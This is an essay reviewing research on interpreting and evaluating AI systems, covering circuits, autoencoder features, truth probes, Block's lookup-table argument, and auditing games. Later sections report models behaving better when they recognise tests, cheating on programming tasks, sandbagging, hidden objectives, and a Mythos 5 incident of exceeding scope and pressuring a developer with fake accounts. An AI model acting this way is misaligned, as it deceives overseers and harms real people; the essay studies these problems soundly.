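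The 85 circuits must overlap a good deal, since they share six hidden neurons, but the problem grows with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them predict and control the behaviour well enough. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This position is sensible for an engineer who wants to correct an error, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network follows. That question may have no single answer.

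Recent studies disagree about how much it matters which circuit researchers find in a language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits were interchangeable. If that is typical, researchers can use any of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not interchangeable. In that case, the explanation depends partly on the researchers' choices.

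### Features in untrained networks

Features could be an effect of the autoencoder or of the text, much as microscopists once worried that the Golgi apparatus was only an effect of their stain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using several open language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything the models had learned, and trained autoencoders on the randomized models.

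Another language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used its descriptions to judge which words activated them. In the largest model tested, the descriptions worked about as well for the random network as for the trained one, possibly because text itself has a lot of structure that even a random network preserves. For example, a network can have a feature that responds only to the word "mango", which is easy to describe, without any training.

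Training did have an effect that these scores did not measure. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models continued to respond to only one or a few words.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and made part of the autoencoder random instead. For example, they required the patterns to stay close to random starting values. They then compared these autoencoders with ones that had trained freely:

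| Test | Trained freely | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to what the model says | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying, because intervention is supposed to expose parts that are not real. Evidently a pattern can be useful for controlling a model's output without being a unit of the model's own computation. The journal example shows that altering certain features in Haiku changes the year it predicts, but it can't show that those features are the only or best way to divide up the computation, which is the difficulty Franklin-Hall raises with the quarter-neurons.

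Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns to test whether autoencoders could find those patterns. When some patterns were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of them, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type found 43% of the patterns.

### A test of usefulness at Google DeepMind

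Even if features are not a model's true units, they might still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful requests. Some requests came with jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to comply when it would normally refuse. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included new jailbreaks. A probe that took a weighted sum of the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

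The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though it did not call them useless. Their features had exposed flaws in the data. For instance, prompts from one source tended to end in a bracket, which a classifier could have exploited. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

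The experiment fairly tests whether features help with this task, but it is weaker evidence about whether they are real. A model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case a good autoencoder would have no single feature for it. The probe could still succeed by combining many other concepts.

### The researcher's choice of concepts

Probes can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's black and white discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then used probes to test whether its activations encoded the discs' positions.

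Probes that took a simple weighted sum did badly at telling whether each square was black, white or empty. More complicated probes did well, which suggested that the model kept track of the board but represented it in a complicated way. Neel Nanda and two colleagues then labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and simple probes worked very well. The model predicts moves for black and white in turn, so the same black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next.

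The first result was correct for the labels it used, but the representation seemed complex because those labels described the board from a spectator's point of view. The better labels describe it from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. In both studies, changing the represented board changed which moves the model predicted, so the model was using that representation. A failed probe may only mean that the researcher tested for the wrong concept.

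### Whether internal findings show understanding

Philosophers have used such findings to argue about whether language models understand anything. According to a common view, models merely reproduce statistical patterns in text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this view is becoming untenable. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds:

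- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
- **Understanding of the state of the world** connects concepts in facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule. Some networks memorise their training examples for a long time and then quite suddenly begin to solve new ones. They usually become simpler inside as they do so.

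Besides looking at correlations, researchers change features and observe how the model's output changes. When they forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that it *was* the bridge. The feature therefore helps cause what the model says about the bridge.

This evidence helps with Ned Block's lookup-table machine, which is a difficult case for Ryle. Someone who looked inside that machine could tell it from an intelligent person, and what researchers have found inside language models isn't just a table. But a critic such as Coulter, who thinks understanding lies in what one can go on to do, would not accept that a feature is a concept just because it connects the right inputs and outputs.

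He could also ask what makes it wrong for the feature to be active when the topic is Claude's body. Beckmann and Queloz answer that training selects features for what they do, which gives each feature a function it can fail to perform. This is a reasonable way to get a standard of correctness from causes. However, training rewards predicting text, and people write many false things, so a feature could perform its function perfectly by helping the model predict a common mistake.

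Haiku's addition does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. To add 36 and 59, Haiku combines a memorised table with an estimate, so it does more than recall the sum but does not apply one compact rule. Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures. They hold that models use crude and sophisticated mechanisms side by side, and that this affects how far people should trust the models. On this view, it makes more sense to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer than whether the model understands in general.

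### The case against the whole project

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should expect attempts to explain a model from its internals to fail. They note that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and that a driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over the next. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and if a paragraph that a person could grasp explained its behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short explanation must also leave out unusual cases, where accidents tend to happen.

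Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns from a decade of interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, for example, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. The components they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The size of a language model is a strong objection to explaining the whole model in a paragraph. It is a weaker objection to explaining a particular behaviour, because that explanation can leave out most of the model, just as Putnam's explanation of why a square peg won't fit a round hole leaves out the peg's molecules. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an explanation tested on ordinary prompts may fail on the unusual ones that matter for safety.

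Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. Kästner and Crook argue that testing cannot cover every situation a system will meet, so people need to know how its parts work together. The CLIP case is some evidence for this method, but it doesn't show that the method will work for much larger models.

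Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which works with broad patterns across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses characteristics such as honesty. They disagree with mechanistic researchers about the size of the parts to study and whether researchers need to know how those parts interact. Their argument does not support the view that the explanation of intelligent behaviour lies outside the system.

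A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a field with many methods but no agreed standards yet. It divides the field into six research orientations. Some researchers still aim for a complete account of a model. Others want tools for a particular safety task, study how mechanisms form during training, or try to get models to interpret themselves. The survey proposes a common framework for judging claims about mechanisms and cites recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

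The paper leaves open whether current methods are good enough to deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. It includes deception among them, since a model that behaves well under test may behave differently elsewhere. It treats internal evidence and behavioural evaluation as methods to combine, and lists the question of when it is necessary to understand the mechanism at all as an open problem.

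## Explaining a language model from its observed performance

Behavioural evaluation means judging an AI system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside. Barez and colleagues would combine this method with internal evidence. Most evaluations end with a score. To explain the score, researchers have to vary the inputs, see which changes affect the outputs, and rule out other explanations for the same result.

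The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse who in the early 1900s answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, fourteen times for 7 × 2. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) describes how investigators questioned him with and without a crowd, with blinkers on and off, and with questioners who did or did not know the answer. Hans's success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. The investigators worked out, without examining his brain, that he knew no arithmetic and was reading slight cues that people gave unintentionally.

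### Different accounts of the same score

Suppose a language model gets 90 out of 100 questions right on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, about giving change. Every customer in the benchmark pays with a ten. The model might be subtracting the price from the payment. But it might also be subtracting the price from ten whatever the customer pays, or recalling answers it saw in training. All three accounts predict a score of 90, so the tester changes the questions:

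| What the model does | Original questions | New prices, all paid with a ten | Original prices, half paid with a twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the price from the payment | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Subtracts the price from ten | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Recalls answers from training | 90 | Close to 0 | About 45 |

The test needs both new prices, to detect a model that recalls answers, and payments with a twenty, to detect one that ignores the payment. The tester should also read the wrong answers, because a score of 45 could just mean that larger sums are harder for the model. If the model gives 6.60 as the change from a twenty for a 3.40 mango, and most of its other mistakes are also off by exactly ten, larger sums are probably not the problem.

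Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system did on a particular test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which infers what properties of the system produced the result. For a system that solves mazes, a performance-oriented report might give the percentage of test mazes it solved, and a capability-oriented report the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. Replacing the hard mazes with easy ones would raise the percentage but leave the largest size unchanged. However, researchers have to know what makes a maze difficult before they can infer a capability from the results.

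Burden also argues that people evaluate systems to predict how they will behave later. A prediction can fail because the test doesn't suit the system. For example, a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because dogs can't read. A prediction can also fail because the system is used in different conditions from those in the test.

Some competing explanations of a language model's behaviour always predict the same answers, so testers cannot determine which is right by changing the questions. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying the 1, but a tester who saw only its correct answer could not tell.

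### Reading beliefs from the inside

It is harder to test whether a language model believes anything than whether it can give change. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to read beliefs and desires from a model's internals. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as believing or hoping that it is hot outside.

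Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a model that represents members of some group being refused loans might have this as a belief about the world or as a goal.

He proposes a long-term project called thought logging. A thought logger would take a full description of what a model is computing and list the model's attitudes as they change. For a chess-playing system, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

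The project has a precedent in philosophy. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out what another person believes, wants and means from behaviour alone. The following year David Lewis asked the same question about a man called Karl, but let the interpreter know every physical fact about him. Researchers have something close to this knowledge of a neural network, though nobody has it of a person.

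They still need a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories, information and use. According to the first, a state represents cats if it is active when cats are around. According to the second, it represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats. Probes test for information and interventions for use. Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly think a theory needs both.

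He acknowledges that current methods fall short. In one line of work, researchers altered a middle layer of a model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would do both. The researchers had found and changed something inside the model, but it took further prompts to show that this was not much like a belief.

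### How truth probes work and where they fail

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. To train the probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false), record its activations at one layer, and label each set of activations accordingly. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations and label a statement true if the sum is above zero. The probe's only input is the activations, so if it does well on new statements, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth.

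*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews an attempt to detect truth from a language model's internal states. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on affirmative statements, but Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that it failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues later found two directions in models' activations, one that tracks truth in general and one whose relation to truth depends on whether the statement is negated. This could mislead a probe if, for example, each signal were either +1 or −1 and the probe had learned to add the general signal to twice the one affected by negation.

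| Statement | General signal | Signal affected by negation | Probe's score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 3 | True |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −3 | False |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 | False, wrongly |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 1 | True, wrongly |

The two signals always agree on affirmative statements, so training the probe on those alone does not favour the general one. Adding negated statements to the training set would fix this particular problem. The change benchmark had the same fault, because the customer always paid with a ten, and the test could not distinguish the payment from the number ten. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success with large models. They found a clearer representation of truth and could make a model treat a false statement as true by altering its activations.

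A better probe might still track something other than truth. For example, experts widely believe most of the true statements in a training set, so a probe for expert opinion would get nearly all the same labels right. Friedman and Duede compare this with the Othello probes, whose results changed when researchers relabelled the discs.

### Believing and accepting

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. Such states should mostly be true where one would expect the system to know the truth, be consistent with one another, occur across many subjects, and help produce the system's outputs. Friedman and Duede mainly object that a state could meet these conditions without being a belief.

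They take their alternative from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguished believing something from accepting it. A person who accepts something treats it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not she believes it. A mango vendor who doubts her scales may still rely on them all morning because checking every weight would take too long, but she would stop if asked to weigh gold. On this view, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, while what a person accepts varies with what is at stake.

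Researchers would therefore have to vary the stakes and the evidence one at a time to find out whether a model believes a statement or only accepts it. Friedman and Duede think existing probes are much too coarse for this. They say even designing a suitable set of training examples would be a research project, and conclude that researchers have to study what models do in many different contexts.

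The argument works against a probe that researchers train on one list of sentences and then read in one kind of situation. But they could also read a probe repeatedly while changing the stakes. If the signal for "true" weakened when a mistake became more serious, while the evidence stayed the same, that would be internal evidence of acceptance.

Behaviour is similarly ambiguous. A person who is 90% sure that a mushroom is edible may be willing to photograph it as an edible mushroom but not to eat it. She is equally confident in both cases, but she needs more confidence to eat it. Likewise, a model that stopped acting on a statement when the stakes rose might still believe it just as strongly. Researchers need to vary the context whether they collect behavioural or internal evidence, and doing so does not make internal evidence redundant.

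### The parallel with neuroscience

Friedman and Duede model their proposal on a 2017 article by John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that neuroscientists had become too absorbed in recording and altering circuits. Krakauer and colleagues remark that nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would conclude that flight exists. Someone who had first watched birds flap their wings would know what to look for in a feather.

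Their more detailed example is about weakly electric fish, which find their way in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two of these fish meet, they alter their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers studied this response by applying signals that covered a fish's whole body. They later observed fish catching prey, and realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that affect only a small area of the body. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

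The fish research supports studying behaviour along with mechanisms, rather than instead of them. The researchers learned which input to use by watching the fish hunt, and then found the mechanism by investigating the nervous system. Jonas and Kording similarly said that a simpler task would have made their microprocessor results easier to interpret.

Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's natural environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the wording and purpose of the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. Jiayi Geng and colleagues varied the last of these in 2025. They asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the question, received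 messages meant to persuade them, or read about it. Afterwards, both their stated views and their choices had shifted.

Friedman and Duede acknowledge that Geng and colleagues' result can be stated without saying that the models believe anything. They consider this an advantage, since someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know that long conversations can change what it does. But it also means the experiment doesn't settle their question about believing and accepting.

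Another of their examples is a weaker explanation. Peiqi Sui, Duede and colleagues found that invented answers from language models tend to read more like stories than accurate ones do, so a user could sensibly check a reply that seems unusually story-like. This is a useful warning sign, like a falling barometer, but it does not explain why the model made something up.

To support stronger conclusions, Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. A test is severe only if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. The original change benchmark is not a severe test of whether the model subtracts the price from the payment, because a model that always subtracts the price from ten would also pass.

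### Block's lookup-table machine

Even severe tests examine only what a system does. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that behaviour alone can never establish intelligence. It defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. Block does not require those processes to resemble human ones, so Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still count as intelligent.

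His opponent defines intelligence in conversation as the capacity to give sensible replies to anything anyone might say. Block imagines a machine that has this capacity for an hour. Its programmers write out every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence.
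2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence.
3. It picks one at random and types the next line.
4. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for stored conversations that match everything typed so far, and continues in the same way.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation started.

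The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block starts from George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the sentences, this reduces the number to (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still impossibly large.

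McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes a more careful estimate. He limits each of the judge's turns to 500 characters, made up mostly of words from a list of 10,000 common ones, and gets about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, which are extremely small units used in physics. McDermott gives a total of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ for 50 turns, though his figures imply more than 10¹⁸³⁰⁰.

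Block replies that the size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence by behaviour. A single possible counterexample, however impractical, is enough to refute a definition. But size matters a great deal if we use behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it cannot contain a ready-made reply to every conversation. If it gives sensible replies to all sorts of new questions, it must be working out at least some of them.

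Block suggests that a program combining a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people. McDermott answers that nobody has shown how tricks could shrink the table enough without solving the hard problems of language and reasoning that the table was supposed to avoid.

McDermott also denies that the full machine would obviously be unintelligent. If programmers had a program that simulated a person's mind, they could use automatic methods to convert it, step by step, into a table of its replies. McDermott sees no reason to credit the original program with mental states but not the converted one. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, so Block's example provides no evidence about the importance of inner processes.

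A smaller example of Block's is more convincing because someone could try it. Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learned this would stop thinking of Jones as a genius, which supports Block's claim that we care how a person produces a performance. But an organiser could catch Jones without looking inside his head, by asking him to play one grandmaster at a time.

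### The case against black-box testing

Grzankowski applies Block's argument to a well-known study of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave the model new problems in mathematics, coding, law and other fields, drawing on psychologists' ideas about testing intelligence. They concluded that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They looked only at inputs and outputs, which Grzankowski calls a black-box method.

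He objects that tests designed for people and animals depend on background knowledge. When a child passes a test that adults pass by thinking, we infer that the child is thinking too, partly because we know that children's brains are like adults' brains. We have no such reason to expect a language model to work as we do, and it has also trained on an enormous amount of human writing. This is the reverse of Burden's point about the dog, since a test that doesn't suit a system can overstate its abilities as well as understate them.

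Grzankowski also argues that a system might imitate intelligence without having any. One could adapt Block's machine, which is a lookup table, to pass Microsoft's tests. A defender of GPT-4 might reply that, unlike a lookup table, GPT-4 copes with new requests. Grzankowski answers with an example from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between castaways on two islands. It learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers them itself. The octopus can respond flexibly without knowing what words such as "coconut" refer to.

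Grzankowski thinks the octopus lacks sensitivity to meaning. He borrows an account of this sensitivity from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a certain brain state reliably occurs in an animal when there is fruit overhead. The animal comes to raise its arm whenever it is in that state, because doing so gets it food. On Dretske's account, the state then means that there is fruit overhead, and this meaning helps explain what the animal does. Training could give a language model states with meanings of this kind, and Grzankowski thinks researchers have to look inside the model to find them. He counts the Othello model's board as a promising case.

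In his other case, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, is given a sentence in which John and Mary have gone shopping and which breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model supplies "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found that it does this by picking out the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and producing the one that is left. Grzankowski doubts that this counts as linguistic competence, though the answer may look like an understanding of giving, or at least of grammar.

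The example is a good argument for looking inside the model, because few testers would have guessed the rule from its answers. Once testers know the rule, though, they can try it on a new sentence: "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary sat down and John gave a bottle of milk to". Both names now occur twice, so the rule gives no answer, but anyone who understands the sentence would still say "Mary". A behavioural test can therefore show how far a hypothesis from an internal study holds. Testers sometimes find the right hypothesis without any internal study, as they did with Clever Hans.

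### When a model recognises a test

All these tests assume that the system would respond the same way if nobody were testing it. Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or appears to recognise that it is being tested, puts that assumption in doubt.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

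Models often don't mention what they have recognised. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier UK AISI tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that it thought it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching its output for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases in which it recognised a test.

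A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term evaluation invariance for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Test results for an invariant model would still be informative even if it recognised every test.

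Anthropic used interpretability tools to study how awareness of being tested affected Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An investigator with these tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in audits, and another model scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures do not show the direction or size of the changes in those choices. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it treats the situation as unreal.

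A behavioural experiment can measure the direction and size of an effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. In some runs, the first line of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Runs with cheating, no added line | Runs with cheating, line added |
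|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The comparison covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Even so, the drop from 34% to 7% suggests that Fable 5.2's good behaviour depended heavily on being told about the test. A researcher who had run only the version with the extra line would have reported 7%, which would have been evidence of how the model behaves when told it is in a benchmark.

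The 34% rate is also not the one to expect in ordinary use. The task was an artificial temptation even without the extra line, and the model may have suspected this in some runs. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a standard programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. To use either figure to predict what ordinary users would see, a researcher would need evidence about how the model behaves in conditions like theirs.

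### An incident with two explanations

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

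Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

The model's answers to direct questions suggest that it did not believe its targets were simulated. It may still have accepted this in Bratman's sense, as something to act on during the task. Or its reasoning about a simulation may have had little influence on the attack. Researchers cannot decide between these explanations by reading the transcripts, but they could look for an internal representation of the targets as simulated and test whether altering it changed the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat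 harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that decides on bad grounds that people aren't real could make the same mistake outside a test.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict the same good score, as the rival explanations of the change benchmark did. But if the newer models stopped suspecting a test, the training explanation predicts that they would still behave well, while the awareness explanation predicts that they would behave worse.

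### Auditing experiments

Researchers can compare internal and behavioural methods fairly only on a question whose answer somebody already knows. In an auditing game, one group of researchers builds a hidden property into a model and another group tries to find it. Jonas and Kording used a microprocessor whose workings were already known for much the same reason.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) based their game on reward models, which are networks that score a language model's replies during training. They trained a language model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores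 from reward models.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so their success does not show how much studying the model's internals contributed. Only one team lacked access to the weights and training data, so its failure could partly be bad luck.

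*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) compared individual tools on 56 purpose-built models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing the regulation of AI, that it would not admit to when asked. The auditor was an AI agent, so the researchers could give the same auditor different tools. It did best with tools that had other models write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for looking inside the model helped in some cases, but less. Some tools did well when tested separately but did not make the agent more successful.

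The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the auditors were looking for different things. A hidden behaviour appears whenever someone finds the right prompt, so trying many prompts is a good strategy. In the earlier game, the teams had to find a single aim behind several odd behaviours, so a team that noticed the chocolate in the recipes would still have had to work out why it was there.

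In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of a game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did, but could not do so reliably. Training the models on a correct example restored the full performance of those that were sandbagging, but it sometimes improved the others too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

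## AI systems in use among people

Testers and auditors choose their own prompts and score the replies by their own schemes, but other users of AI systems have to decide what to ask and what to make of the answer, often with other people in the room. Ethnomethodologists and conversation analysts study how these users do this, mostly by recording them. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 such studies published between 1994 and 2022.

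Robots appear in 27 of the studies, voice interfaces such as Alexa in 13, and animated characters on a screen in 9. Only two are about chatbots. In 11 studies, a hidden person operated the machine. The search ended in December 2022, just as chatbots built on language models were becoming popular, so the review mainly covers how people deal with older and more rigid machines.

Only 11 studies used recordings of events that would have happened without the researchers. In 23, the researchers recruited people or supplied the machine, but recorded outside a laboratory. Twenty took place in laboratories (one study belongs to both groups). Mlynář and colleagues quote Dourish and Button's remark that "laboratory studies are hardly the stuff of ethnomethodology". Someone who has agreed to spend an hour with a robot is likely to be more patient with it than a passer-by.

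### What the recordings show

Miscommunication is the main topic of 14 studies. For example, some robots stop listening while they speak, to avoid mistaking their own voice for the user's. People usually start an answer as soon as a question could be over, which is often too early for such a robot to hear them. After a few failures, people learn to wait longer before answering. When a robot conducting an interview fails to accept an answer, people first repeat or rephrase it. If that doesn't work, some say "skip", and others change their answer to one that lets the robot continue, which makes those answers less reliable as data.

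Another 14 studies concentrate on gaze, smiles, movement and displays of emotion, where timing matters a great deal. Users of Cozmo, a small robot that communicates only by sounds and movements, carry on after it makes a happy noise but go back and try to put something right after a sad one.

Six studies focus on how people begin and end an encounter. Lenny, a telephone program designed to waste unwanted callers' time, plays recorded lines whenever the caller falls silent. The first lines sound willing to talk, and later ones give the impression of trouble hearing. Lenny keeps callers on the line for almost ten minutes on average. People leaving a robot often say something like "I have to go" but don't give it time to reply. Over ten days, one user of a robot health coach increasingly left without saying goodbye, much as people do when they switch off an appliance.

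Most of the 53 studies apply conversation analysts' established topics to machines, and many offer advice to designers. Mlynář and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria excluded a second body of work, which is closer to Garfinkel's programme. Its researchers ask what makes something count as AI, and they often learn the practice they are studying, as Garfinkel's principle of unique adequacy requires. Philippe Sormani assembled a do-it-yourself AI kit from its manual and kept running into problems that did not fit the kit's marketing. Lucy Suchman and Randall Trigg recorded two AI researchers turning an everyday situation into a written scenario, and then into formal notation for a program.

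Applied studies produce findings that engineers can use and other researchers can check, but most assume that the machine is a participant in the conversation. The other studies question that assumption, but their results are hard to combine because each depends so heavily on the details of one setting.

### Voice assistants at home

In *Conversational AI*, Reeves and Porcheron (2022) analyse recordings from homes where people lived with an Amazon Echo for a month. The equipment saved the minute before and the minute after each use, according to the published transcripts, *Voice interfaces in everyday life*. The recordings therefore include what people said to one another as well as to Alexa, the Echo's voice service.

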